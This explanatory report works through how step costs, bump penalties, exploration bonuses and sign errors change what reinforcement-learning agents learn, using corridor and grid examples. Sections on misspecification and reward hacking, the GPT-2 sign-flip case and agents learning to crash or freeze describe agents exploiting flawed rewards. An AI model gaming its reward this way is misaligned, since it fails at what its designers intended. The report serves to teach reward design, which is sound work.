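# How Small Penalties and Exploration Rewards Change What Reinforcement-Learning Agents Do

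## What does a reward tell a learning agent, and what is reward shaping?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns how to act by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, from the environment. The agent learns by adjusting its behaviour to make its total reward over time as large as possible. In this report, the designer is the person who writes the rule that determines the rewards.

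The obvious way to reward a robot for finding its way out of a maze is to give it +1 when it reaches the exit and 0 otherwise. This is the task reward, the reward for what the designer wants done. It is also a sparse reward, meaning it is zero almost everywhere, so a robot that starts by moving at random may wander for a long time before it receives a nonzero reward. Designers are therefore tempted to add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to guide or speed up learning. A step cost, for example, is a small negative reward on every time step that pushes the robot to hurry. A bump penalty is a negative reward for hitting a wall, after which the run continues. An exploration bonus is a positive reward for visiting places the robot has not seen.

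Each reward gives the agent very little information. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) contrast rewards with the corrected examples that other kinds of machine learning use. A reward measures how good the agent's action was, but it does not identify the best action or show whether a better one existed. The agent can find that out only by trying other actions.

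### The maze in numbers

A smaller version of the maze is a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with the exit just beyond C. The state is the situation in which the agent chooses an action, which here is the cell the robot occupies. The two actions are left and right. Moving left in A hits the wall and leaves the robot in A. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, which starts in A and ends at the exit or at a time limit.

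What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on. Usually later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight out of the corridor collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A robot that first bumps into the left-hand wall needs four moves and gets a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, so discounting alone favours the quicker route.

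If γ = 1, that preference disappears. Every run that ends at the exit has a return of exactly 1, however many moves it took. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping, does not discount, and finds after a while that the robot is getting no better at escaping. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly, but the reward does not depend on how long it takes.

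The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. The value of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. For a robot that heads straight for the exit after its first move, the corridor has these action values:

| Cell | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.729 (hits the wall) | 0.81 |
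| B | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.81 | 1 |

Moving right has the higher value in every cell, so "always move right" is the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return. A policy is optimal only relative to the reward the designer wrote down, which may not match what the designer intended.

### Learning from one move at a time

A real agent does not start with this table and has to estimate it. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to do so. The agent keeps an estimate Q for every pair of state and action, and revises one estimate after each move:

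new Q(state, action) = old Q(state, action) + α × [reward + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(state, action)]

After each move, the agent adds the reward it received to its discounted estimate of the best next action's value. It then shifts its old estimate of the move's value part of the way towards this sum, and the step size α sets how far.

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α = 0.5. The first time the robot steps from C to the exit, its estimate for "right in C" rises from 0 to 0.5. No other estimate changes, because every earlier move earned 0 and led to a cell with estimates of 0. In the next episode, the step from B to C raises "right in B" to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because C now has a nonzero estimate. The estimate for "right in A" can't change until the third episode. The effect of the exit's reward spreads backwards through the maze, but only after the robot has reached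 the exit once by chance.

The estimates converge on the true optimal values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes meet certain technical conditions. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, will not keep trying them all. The common remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent takes the highest-estimate action most of the time but, with a small probability ε, picks at random among all the actions. Sutton and Barto compared the two methods on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among ten actions with noisy rewards. The greedy agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. With ε = 0.1 the agent usually found it, but could never choose it more than 91% of the time, because nine in ten of its random picks went to other actions.

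### Two effects of an added reward

A shaping reward can change which policy is optimal. Even when it doesn't, it can change which policy the agent finds in the time it has. These two effects need different fixes, and a designer may not be able to tell them apart from a learning curve alone.

The corridor shows how an added reward can change the optimal policy. Suppose the designer gives the robot a bonus of 0.2 every time it enters B, to encourage progress, and sets no time limit. From A, a robot that heads for the exit has a return of 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. A robot that shuttles between A and B forever receives 0.2 on every second move, for a return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05. Never leaving is therefore the better policy, and a more capable learner would settle on it more reliably. With a bonus of 0.1, heading for the exit is better, with a return of 0.91 against about 0.53 for shuttling.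 The two returns are equal when the bonus is 0.19.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) found evidence for the other effect. They used a small textbook grid with a goal to reach and lava to avoid, where one move in five slips sideways, and chose in advance the policy they wanted the agent to learn. Of roughly ten million random reward functions, about 5,000 (0.05%) made that policy optimal. They ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps under each of the 5,000 and counted how often the agent's preferred action was the intended one. The counts varied widely, even though the same policy was optimal every time. The usual rewards for this grid are a penalty of 0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for lava. Even a small adjustment, to a penalty of 0.0223 per step and +0.6119 for the goal, raised the number of correct choices from 83,666 to 88,364 in 100,000 steps.

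Part of the explanation is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Sowerby and colleagues also tested a corridor of 60 cells with γ = 0.95. When the only reward is +1 at the exit, its discounted value from the far end is only 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485, and wasting a move there reduces that by a twentieth, about 0.0024. Small errors in the estimates can easily exceed this gap. With −1 per step and nothing at the exit, wasting the same move reduces the return by 0.0485. Walking straight to the exit is optimal in both cases, but Q-learning learned to do so faster with the step penalty.

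However, extra guidance does not always speed up learning. When the same researchers added milestones every three cells, each with a penalty of 0.7 instead of the usual 1, the agent learned more slowly than it did without milestones. Milestones whose rewards rose towards the exit did help. Both schemes left the intended policy optimal, so checking only for that property would not have revealed that the first scheme slowed learning.

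Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that shaping can make an agent learn faster while lowering the best performance it can ever reach. This combination is the most awkward case, because the designer sees the faster learning but may miss the lower limit on performance. Safeguards exist, notably potential-based shaping, a form of added reward whose theory Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

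What an agent learns also depends on the algorithm. In an example from Sutton and Barto, two algorithms learn different routes from the same rewards. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, receiving a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, which sends it back to the start. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, but the agent sometimes falls because ε-greedy selection makes one move in ten at random. Sarsa, a similar algorithm whose estimates account for those random moves, learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

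### What to achieve, not how to achieve it

Sutton and Barto's rule of thumb is to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, and to put any advice about how to achieve it somewhere else. In chess, their example, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. If a designer rewarded the agent for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board, as good players tend to do, the agent might find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. According to Knox and colleagues, the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, by Russell and Norvig, gives nearly the same advice.

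The rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Just before stating it, Sutton and Barto suggest that a robot that collects empty soda cans might get negative reward "when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it". Avoiding bumps could be part of what the designer wants or only a way to get it.

Whether a collision penalty is part of the goal or only guidance on how to reach it depends on whether the designer minds the collisions themselves. In an office, a collision can dent the robot or hurt someone, so avoiding collisions is part of the job. In a simulated maze, a collision does no damage and only wastes a move, so the penalty is just navigation guidance. Knox and colleagues distinguish rewards that measure outcomes the designer cares about from rewards that measure only a habit that usually goes with good results. If two rewards both measure such outcomes and their weights are right,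 giving up some of one for more of the other can be exactly what the designer would want. If a reward measures only a habit, an agent can collect more of it while the overall result gets worse. One practical test is to imagine a robot that gets out sooner by scraping along a wall. If the designer would be pleased with that robot, the reward should not penalize touching the wall.

The same test applies to the other additions. A step penalty measures an outcome if time matters, and Sutton and Barto recommend a reward of −1 per step for a robot that should escape a maze quickly. An exploration bonus is nearly always a hint, since few people who want a robot out of a maze care how many dead ends it inspected. Even a penalty that measures something important, such as collisions, can be far too small or far too large.

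The rule that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how, has exceptions. Sutton and Barto describe a study in which Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. One reward was based on the altitude gained by the end of the flight, with a large penalty for touching the ground. It specified almost nothing beyond the goal, and the agent failed to learn from it in flights of realistic length. The reward that worked best was given every second for the vertical speed and acceleration of the surrounding wind, which hinted at where to fly. Sutton and Barto also note that animals evolved a liking for certain tastes because they cannot measure nutrition directly. An agent with limited time and senses may likewise get closer to the designer's goal when it is rewarded for pursuing a different one.

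Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward unchanged and put the hint into the agent's initial value estimates. In the corridor, the agent would start with higher estimates near the exit and correct them through experience. They caution that this does not always speed up learning.

### When the written reward is wrong

A reward is misspecified when its optimal policy is not what the designer wanted. The corridor reward that gives 0.2 for each visit to B is misspecified because its optimal policy never reaches the exit.

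Reward hacking is when an agent scores highly on the reward as written but fails at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces can capture many of them and still lose its games.

Misspecification is a fault in the reward that exists before any agent trains, and it does not always lead to hacking, which is something an agent does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) stress in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that agents often fail to reach the optimal policy, and that behaviour can change abruptly when learning improves. A weak learner in the corridor might leave through the exit by accident for many episodes before it discovers that shuttling earns more reward.

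For that reason, their formal definition calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, whether or not either policy is optimal. Suppose a householder values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the written reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the written reward and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the householder would prefer to have the two rooms clean. If the written reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the householder's values, even though it still omits the kitchen.

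Knox and colleagues object to the word "hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. The objection is fair, and it points to what usually has to be fixed, which is the reward values the designer wrote.

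## How does a tiny cost per step or per bump change the best behaviour?

In a corridor where every move works as intended, a penalty per step or per bump does not change the best policy, whatever its size. The best route out is already the shortest and touches no wall, so the penalties only make the other routes less attractive. Small penalties matter when moves can go wrong, because the agent then has to weigh a slow, safe route against a quick, risky one.

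The standard example is a small grid in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition). Sowerby and colleagues tested their random rewards on the same grid.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | solid block | | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | START | | | |

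Coordinates give the column and then the row, so START is (1,1) and the −1 exit is (4,2). The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.1. If it runs into the edge of the grid or the solid block, it stays where it is.

Because the agent can slip, a fixed list of moves is not enough. From START, the sequence Up, Up, Right, Right, Right reaches the +1 exit with a probability of only about 0.328. The agent needs a policy that gives a move for every square it might slip into.

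Every square except the exits gives the same small reward, −0.04 in the standard version, which is a penalty of 0.04 per step. There is no discounting, so a run that reaches the +1 exit after ten steps has a return of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

### One number, many policies

Russell and Norvig keep everything else fixed and vary the reward per step. They show the best policy for four ranges:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
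|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risks at all |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits forever |

These figures come from the third edition, and other editions print different ones. The usual reward of −0.04 per step falls between the second and third ranges. At that value the best policy is fairly cautious, and an agent in (3,1) takes the long way round to the left instead of passing the −1 exit.

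The third range produces the strangest behaviour. At (4,1), in the bottom right-hand corner, the −1 exit is directly above the agent. Moving left would usually take the agent away from the exit, but one time in ten it would slip upwards into it. If the agent presses down against the bottom wall instead, it can only stay put or slip left. The best policy is to keep pressing down until it slips left, which takes ten moves on average, nine of them bumps. At (3,2), where the −1 exit is to the right, the agent presses left against the solid block until it slips up or down. No other policy has a higher expected return, although someone watching would probably conclude that training had failed.

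The book mentions six more optimal policies that it does not show, and an exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* asks the reader to find every threshold. Its hint is that the value of any fixed policy changes linearly with the reward per step. From START, that line is:

value = 1 − 2 × (chance of ending at the −1 exit) − c × (average number of moves)

where c is the step cost. The factor of 2 is the difference between the two exits. The no-risk policy takes 7.68 moves on average and never ends at the −1 exit, so its value is 1 − 7.68c. Suppose the agent changes one thing and goes up at (3,2) instead of pressing against the block. It now needs 6.68 moves on average, but 1 run in 73 ends at the −1 exit, so the value is 0.973 − 6.68c. The lines cross at c = 0.0274. Above that cost, saving one move on average is worth a small chance of disaster.

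Working through the other squares in the same way gives eight thresholds, and so nine policies for step costs above zero:

| Step cost above | What changes in the best policy | Chance of the −1 exit from START |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet; this is the no-risk policy | 0% |
| 0.0221 | At (4,1), Left replaces Down | 0% |
| 0.0274 | At (3,2), Up replaces Left | 1.4% |
| 0.0448 | At (3,1), Up replaces Left | 1.4% |
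| 0.0850 | At (2,1), Right replaces Left | 2.7% |
| 0.4526 | At (4,1), Up replaces Left | 3.6% |
| 0.7311 | At (1,1), Right replaces Up | 18.9% |
| 1.5643 | At (3,1), Right replaces Up | 79.4% |
| 1.6497 | At (3,2), Right replaces Up | 89.0% |

By this calculation, two of the book's limits are slightly off. The second range extends to a cost of 0.4526, not the book's 0.4278, and the first begins at 1.6497, not 1.6284. The book's other two thresholds, 0.0850 and 0.0221, match the calculation.

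The usual step cost of 0.04 is just below the threshold of 0.0448. Rounding it up to 0.05, with the exits and slips unchanged, makes the shortcut from (3,1) the best choice. An agent starting there then has a 12.2% chance of ending at the −1 exit, up from 2.6%.

Even with a step penalty of 0.04, some choices are close. Hahsler calculated the value of each action in *MDP*, a worked version of the grid in code. At (4,1), choosing left is worth 0.428 and choosing down 0.410. The gaps between the best and second-best actions at (3,1) and (3,2) are also about 0.02. With gaps this small, an agent that learns from experience may settle on the cautious policy or the risky one largely by chance.

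Average scores can also hide the difference. Hahsler hand-wrote a simple policy that always goes up to the top row and then right. Over 1,000 simulated runs from START, it averaged 0.699, against 0.737 for the optimal policy. But an agent following the simple policy from (4,1) moves straight up into the −1 exit. Its average return from that square was −0.867, while the optimal value is 0.428. Runs from START rarely pass through (4,1), so a designer who tests only from START would see a slightly lower average and could easily miss the dangerous move at (4,1).

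### Other ways of putting a price on delay

Discounting can have much the same effect as a step penalty. The textbook's companion code, aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, solves the grid with γ = 0.9. For a reward of −0.04 per step, the accompanying text describes the cautious route from (3,1), but the code prints a policy that takes the shortcut, which is correct for that discount factor. Delaying by one move now reduces the return by the 0.04 penalty plus a tenth of the value still to come. Discounting adds several hundredths on this grid, enough to push the total past the thresholds at (3,1) and (2,1).

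A time limit can also change the best action. Russell and Norvig point out that an agent in (3,1) with only three moves left has to go up, because no other route can reach the +1 exit in time. With 100 moves left, it has time to take the safe route. The best action then depends on the number of moves left as well as the square, and an agent that cannot observe that number cannot tell these cases apart.

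Setting the step penalty to zero does not necessarily remove the incentive to finish quickly, because the discount factor and the time limit may already reduce the return an agent gets when it delays.

### Where the threshold of 0.0221 comes from

The first threshold is easy to derive by hand. Let U be the value of (3,1), the square to the left of the corner, and let c be the step cost.

If the agent keeps pressing down at (4,1), each move costs c. With probability 0.9 it is still in the corner afterwards, and with probability 0.1 it has slipped to (3,1):

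Down = −c + 0.9 × Down + 0.1U, which gives Down = U − 10c

If the agent keeps trying to go left, it succeeds with probability 0.8, slips up into the −1 exit with probability 0.1, and slips down into the wall with probability 0.1:

Left = −c + 0.8U − 0.1 + 0.1 × Left, which gives Left = (0.8U − 0.1 − c) / 0.9

Down is better when U − 10c is greater than (0.8U − 0.1 − c) / 0.9. Multiplying out and collecting terms, this becomes:

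c < (1 + U) / 80

The 80 comes from the difference in average moves. Pressing down, the cautious choice, takes 10 moves on average and going left takes 10/9, a difference of 80/9, or nearly nine. Going left carries a one-in-nine chance of falling into the −1 exit, which would turn a value of U into −1. Pressing down is better as long as the penalty for 80/9 extra moves is less than one ninth of that loss, or equivalently, as long as the penalty for 80 moves is less than the whole loss.

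The long way round from (3,1) takes seven moves without slips, and slips raise the average to 10.31. Under the no-risk policy the agent always reaches the +1 exit, so U = 1 − 10.31c. Substituting this into the condition gives 80c < 2 − 10.31c, or c < 2/90.31 ≈ 0.0221. At that cost, both actions at (4,1) are worth about 0.55.

The step cost matters only relative to the exit rewards. If those rewards were +100 and −100, the threshold would be 2.21, and a designer would hardly think of −2 per step as tiny.

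Even with no step cost, moving may be better than waiting. Let U be the value of (3,1), the square to the left of (4,1). With γ = 0.9 and free steps, waiting at (4,1) by pressing down is worth 0.47U, and going left is worth 0.79U − 0.10, so left is better whenever U is above about 0.31. In aimacode's solution, U is 0.345 with a step cost of 0.04, and removing that cost can only raise it.

### What a bump penalty buys

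A designer who watches the no-risk agent bang into walls might well add a bump penalty, b, to stop it. At (4,1), pressing down leads to nine bumps on average before the agent slips free. Going left risks a bump only when the agent slips downwards. The two values become:

Down = U − 10c − 9b

Left = (0.8U − 0.1 − c − 0.1b) / 0.9

and Down is better when:

c + b < (1 + U) / 80

The bump penalty has exactly the same weight as the step cost because the 80/9 extra moves the agent makes to be cautious are all bumps, and each bump incurs both.

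The value of (3,1) falls slightly as well, since the long way round involves 2.31 bumps on average. U is now 1 − 10.31c − 2.31b, and the full condition is:

90.31c + 82.31b < 2

With no step cost, the best policy at (4,1) changes once the bump penalty b exceeds 0.0243, and the agent stops pressing into the wall. With a step cost of 0.01, a bump penalty of 0.0134 is enough. With a step cost of 0.02, a bump penalty of 0.0024 is enough, which is less than a quarter of one per cent of the exit's reward.

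The agent instead goes left and accepts a one-in-nine chance of ending at the −1 exit. Before the penalty, it had no chance of ending there. The new behaviour is more dangerous, although it looks better on video because the agent leaves the corner promptly and seldom touches a wall.

An agent that begins at START and follows the no-risk policy never enters (4,1), but the same thing happens at (3,2), which it does enter when it slips down on its way to the +1 exit. With no step cost, the agent stops pressing into the block there once the bump penalty exceeds 0.047. The average number of bumps per run from START then falls from 1.54 to 0.95. Over 1,000 runs, that means about 590 fewer bumps, but about 14 runs end at the −1 exit, where none did before.

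With a step cost of zero and no bump penalty, the no-risk policy ties for best with other safe policies because waiting carries no penalty. The University of Waterloo's *CS 486/686 Lecture 21 Markov Decision Process* correctly includes zero in the range where the no-risk policy is best. A small bump penalty breaks the tie in favour of safe routes with fewer bumps. Only a larger one makes the agent accept more risk to reduce bumps.

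Whether that trade is a mistake depends on what the rewards stand for. If each bump really does one-twentieth as much harm as missing out on the +1 exit, the agent is right to take the risk. If the bumps are harmless and only look bad, the designer has made the agent take a real risk just to improve its appearance. Making the −1 exit worse would help. With an exit of −10 and no step cost, the agent at (4,1) would tolerate a bump penalty of up to 0.134 before it took the risk. But the designer has to notice the problem first, and may not, because the obvious thing to check after adding a bump penalty is the number of bumps, which would have improved.

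### When the sign is wrong

Some programs store a penalty as a negative reward, and others store it as a positive number and subtract it from the reward. A programmer who confuses the two conventions can subtract a negative number and turn the penalty into a bonus.

Suppose that hitting a wall now earns b instead of costing b. An agent that can hit the wall on every move, forever, collects:

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

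A bonus of b collected at every step forever is worth b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ = 0.99. In the three-cell corridor, a robot in A can walk out for a return of 0.99² = 0.98. If it stays and bumps the wall forever, a bonus of 0.01 per bump, one hundredth of the exit's reward, gives it a return of 1.00. Staying is better, so the robot never leaves.

With γ = 0.9, the same bonus would be harmless. Bumping forever would be worth 0.1 and walking out 0.81, so the bonus would have to exceed 0.081 to keep the robot at the wall. Designers often raise the discount factor towards 1 to make an agent value distant goals, but this also makes the agent more sensitive to any small reward it can collect repeatedly.

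A time limit caps the total return but may hide the fault. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 moves and there is no discounting. For any positive b below one third, a robot that knows how many moves remain does best by hitting the wall 97 times and then walking out on the last three moves, for a return of 1 + 97b. An evaluation that recorded only whether the robot got out would give it a perfect score.

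Replacing the step cost with a positive reward produces the fourth of Russell and Norvig's policies, in which the agent never leaves. In the three squares next to the exits, it tries to move away from them; elsewhere, any move is equally good. Without discounting, staying forever earns an infinite total reward, however small the reward per step. In aimacode's version, with +4 per step and γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40, so the agent has no reason to take the +1 exit.

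In a grid this small, the designer would probably notice an agent that never leaves. In a larger system, a sign error may have a less obvious cause and a worse result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe a sign error that occurred while they were training GPT-2, a language model, with rewards based on human ratings of its text. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a second term, which was meant to keep the model's writing close to ordinary text. Together, the two reversals meant that the model still wrote natural language but was trained towards low ratings. The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. The team was asleep during the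 run and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

Unlike most bugs, this simple sign error did not disrupt learning, so the agent became good at the opposite of the task. The reversed reward favoured what the raters had marked as unwanted, and the more carefully they had marked it, the more precisely the agent was rewarded for it.

### Adding the same amount to every reward

A sign error changes some rewards relative to others, while adding the same constant to every reward keeps the differences between them the same. Whether adding a constant can still change the best behaviour depends on whether the task ends.

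Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a five-by-five grid. An agent that tries to leave the grid stays where it is and gets −1. Any move from square A earns +10 and takes the agent four rows down. Any move from square B earns +5 and takes it two rows down. All other moves earn 0. The task never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The best policy from A is to collect the +10, walk the four squares back, and repeat. Each cycle takes five moves, so the value of A is:

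10 / (1 − 0.9⁵) = 24.4

If we add 1 to every reward, hitting the edge earns 0, an ordinary move earns 1, and a move from A earns 11. The agent receives the extra 1 on every move whatever it does, so the value of every square rises by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the value of A becomes 34.4. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In an exercise after the example, Sutton and Barto ask readers to prove the general rule that adding a constant k to every reward adds k / (1 − γ) to every value.

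The −1 for hitting the edge of this grid discourages the agent because it is lower than the reward for an ordinary move. The penalty doesn't have to be negative, since a reward of 0 would discourage the agent just as much if ordinary moves earned 1.

The next exercise asks what happens in a task with episodes, such as running a maze. There the agent can influence how many rewards it receives, and a constant added to each of them becomes a payment for taking longer. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, adding k to every reward changes the value of walking out from 0.81 to:

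0.81 + k × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.81 + 2.71k

If the designer adds a constant k to every reward, a robot that never leaves the corridor collects 10k. Staying and walking out are worth the same when k = 0.111. When k = 0.2, staying is worth 2 and walking out is worth 1.35, so the best policy is to stay in the corridor forever.

In Russell and Norvig's grid, adding a constant to every reward, including those at the exits, keeps the two exit rewards 2 apart, so the only effective change is to the step penalty. Subtracting 0.01 from every reward raises the usual step penalty from 0.04 to 0.05 and makes the shortcut from (3,1) the best choice. Adding 0.05 instead turns the penalty into a reward of 0.01, and the agent stops leaving. Subtracting a large enough constant makes even the −1 exit attractive, because it ends the episode.

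The two cases become alike if the robot in the corridor keeps receiving the extra 0.2 on every step after it leaves. Staying and leaving then both gain 2, because the robot receives the extra 0.2 forever either way, and leaving is again better by 0.81. The constant is harmful because an ordinary episode stops adding it at the exit.

A designer can run into this just by tidying up the rewards. If someone working on the four-by-three grid wants no negative rewards and adds 1 to all of them, the exits become worth 2 and 0, and each step gives 0.96. The original +1 exit still gives the largest single reward, by the same margin, but with no discounting, an agent that stays away from it collects more after three moves than the exit would have given.

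## When does an agent learn to crash on purpose or to stand still?

An agent may learn to drive into a wall to end the episode, or to stand still, depending on whether crashing, waiting or attempting the task has the highest return. Crashing has the highest return if staying alive brings a larger total penalty than crashing does. Standing still has the highest return if attempting the task risks penalties and waiting carries none. The agent crashes "on purpose" only in the sense that its learning has favoured the crash.

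In Russell and Norvig's grid, the best policy from START usually ends at the −1 exit only when the penalty per step exceeds 1.56. An agent that is still learning can learn to prefer a crash at a much lower penalty, because it compares crashing with the results it currently gets, not with the best possible results.

### A worked example

Suppose that reaching the goal earns 10 and takes 50 steps. Each step costs 0.1, the episode stops after 200 steps, and a crash ends it at once with a penalty of 1. There is no discounting, and to keep the sums simple the crash itself takes no time. A successful attempt returns 10 − 5 = 5, and an attempt that runs out of time returns −20. If the agent succeeds with probability q, trying is worth:

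5q − 20(1 − q) = 25q − 20

Crashing at once is worth −1, so trying is better only if q is above 0.76.

A skilled agent has no reason to crash, since it can collect nearly 5. The optimal policy is the one the designer wanted, and would remain so up to a step cost of 0.22. But a beginner that reaches the goal in one run out of a hundred averages −19.75 when it tries. Apart from its rare successes, its best episodes are those where it hit a wall early, and learning makes those more common. Once it learns to crash within a few steps, it no longer gets the practice that would raise q, so longer training may not help.

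Discounting hardly changes the threshold. With γ = 0.99, the agent still needs a success rate of about 0.71. Raising the goal reward to 100 would lower the threshold to 0.17, which is still far above the success rate of an agent that reaches the goal once in a hundred runs.

### Moving the balance

For a step cost c and a crash penalty C, trying beats crashing at once when:

q > (200c − C) / (10 + 150c)

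An agent that sits through a whole episode receives a total step penalty of 200c. If this total is no larger than the crash penalty, crashing at once is never better than trying, however unskilled the agent is. A designer can check this before training by multiplying the penalty per step by the time limit. In the example, the total is 20 and the crash penalty is only 1, so an unskilled agent can do better by crashing at once.

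One remedy is to cut the step penalty to 0.005, which reduces the total penalty for a full episode to 1. But the agent then has little incentive to finish quickly. A route of 100 steps returns 9.5 and a route of 50 steps returns 9.75, and the penalty for each wasted move is so small that errors in the agent's estimates can easily hide it.

The other obvious remedy is to raise the crash penalty to 20. This works if a failed attempt only runs out of time, but in many tasks a failed attempt ends in an accidental crash. If it does, and there is no step cost, trying is worth 10q − C(1 − q) and waiting is worth 0, so the agent does better by trying only if q is above C / (10 + C). The table compares this threshold with the earlier one.

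| Crash penalty | Success rate needed to beat crashing at once (step cost 0.1, failures run out of time) | Success rate needed to beat standing still (no step cost, failures crash) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 |

A larger crash penalty discourages crashing but makes standing still more attractive. Some step cost helps because it penalizes waiting. With a crash penalty of 20, a step cost of 0.1 and failed attempts that crash after 50 steps, the agent needs a success rate of only 0.17 to do better than waiting, compared with 0.67 without the step cost.

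A designer can also give the agent a small survival reward for every step it keeps running. This removes the reason to crash, but it can also remove the reason to finish. If the survival reward exceeds the step penalty by n, waiting out the episode earns 200n and finishing in 50 steps earns 10 + 50n. When n is above 0.067, even an agent that is certain to succeed earns more by staying away from the goal.

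### Both failures in one hallway

*Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports both failures in training a simulated robot to get past others in spaces such as a hallway wide enough for only one. At each step, the robot was rewarded for reducing its squared distance to the goal and penalized for the energy it used to accelerate and turn. It also received a large reward on arrival. When the reward for a step towards the goal was smaller than the energy penalty, the robot stopped moving and got stuck.

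The researchers could not simply require a minimum speed, because in a narrow hallway the right move is often to stand still and let someone through. Instead, they decided that a step towards the goal should always earn at least 0.01. (Their printed formula takes the minimum of the net reward and 0.01, but a floor needs the maximum.)

When the collision penalty was too high, the robot stayed well away from all obstacles and never entered the hallway, because the area it avoided could cover the whole hallway. When the penalty was too low, the robot collided on purpose, because backing up to let another robot pass counted as negative progress and a collision ended those losses. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the robot a reward of at least 0.01 for every step it stayed alive. In a T-junction with two other robots, a robot trained for a million steps learned both to yield and to overtake,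 and it became more aggressive as training went on.

These lessons come from tuning a reward, not from a controlled comparison, so they show that both failures occur but not at which penalties. The floor of 0.01 also means that a robot no longer loses anything by stepping back, and it can then collect the progress reward again by stepping forward. The reward for arriving has to exceed what the robot could earn by rocking back and forth.

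### An arm that always collided and an arm that avoided contact

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a target behind two pillars that it could not sense. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode. Without an extra penalty for coming near the pillars, the arm's collision rate during training rose to 100%.

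The reward that Hao eventually used suggests a reason. At each step the arm loses 0.05 plus its distance to the target in metres, so an arm 20 centimetres away loses 0.25, more than the collision penalty of 0.2. If the preliminary runs used similar values, the arm lost more by taking one more step than by crashing. The layout could also explain the result. At least one pillar blocks the straight line from the starting position to each target, so an arm that simply heads for the target will collide even if it gains nothing by it. The 100% figure is consistent with either explanation.

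Hao then let the arm pass through the pillars and replaced the crash penalty with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one. The arm learned the task and reached the target without a collision in 92.5% of test episodes. But it passed only 9.6 millimetres from the pillars. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 millimetres, the collision-free success rate fell to 9.5%.

Raising the bump penalty did little to fix this. With the widest pillars, the safe success rate was 8.8% at 25 times the original penalty and 18.0% at 50 times. A penalty for contact is zero whether the arm is one millimetre from a pillar or fifty, so it gives the agent no reason to leave a margin. A penalty that began 80 millimetres from each pillar worked much better. The arm kept 47.9 millimetres away and succeeded safely 89.4% of the time, although its path was about 19% longer.

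Hao's arm did not freeze even at 50 times the original penalty. With pillars of the original size, it still reached the target safely in 90.2% of episodes. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) raised the collision penalty for a different arm, and that arm stopped working. Its task was to press a button in a box with any part of the arm. It received a reward for pressing the button, a tiny reward for being near it, and a penalty of up to 0.2 per step for touching any other part of the box.

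Braun and colleagues first trained the arm with Domino, an existing method that learns several different policies for one task. With a much higher collision penalty, these policies avoided the box and their returns fell almost to zero. An arm that does nothing also earns roughly zero, because the reward has no per-step penalty. Hao's arm, in contrast, kept losing reward for as long as it stayed away from its target. This difference probably helps explain why Braun's arm froze and Hao's did not, though the tasks differ in other ways.

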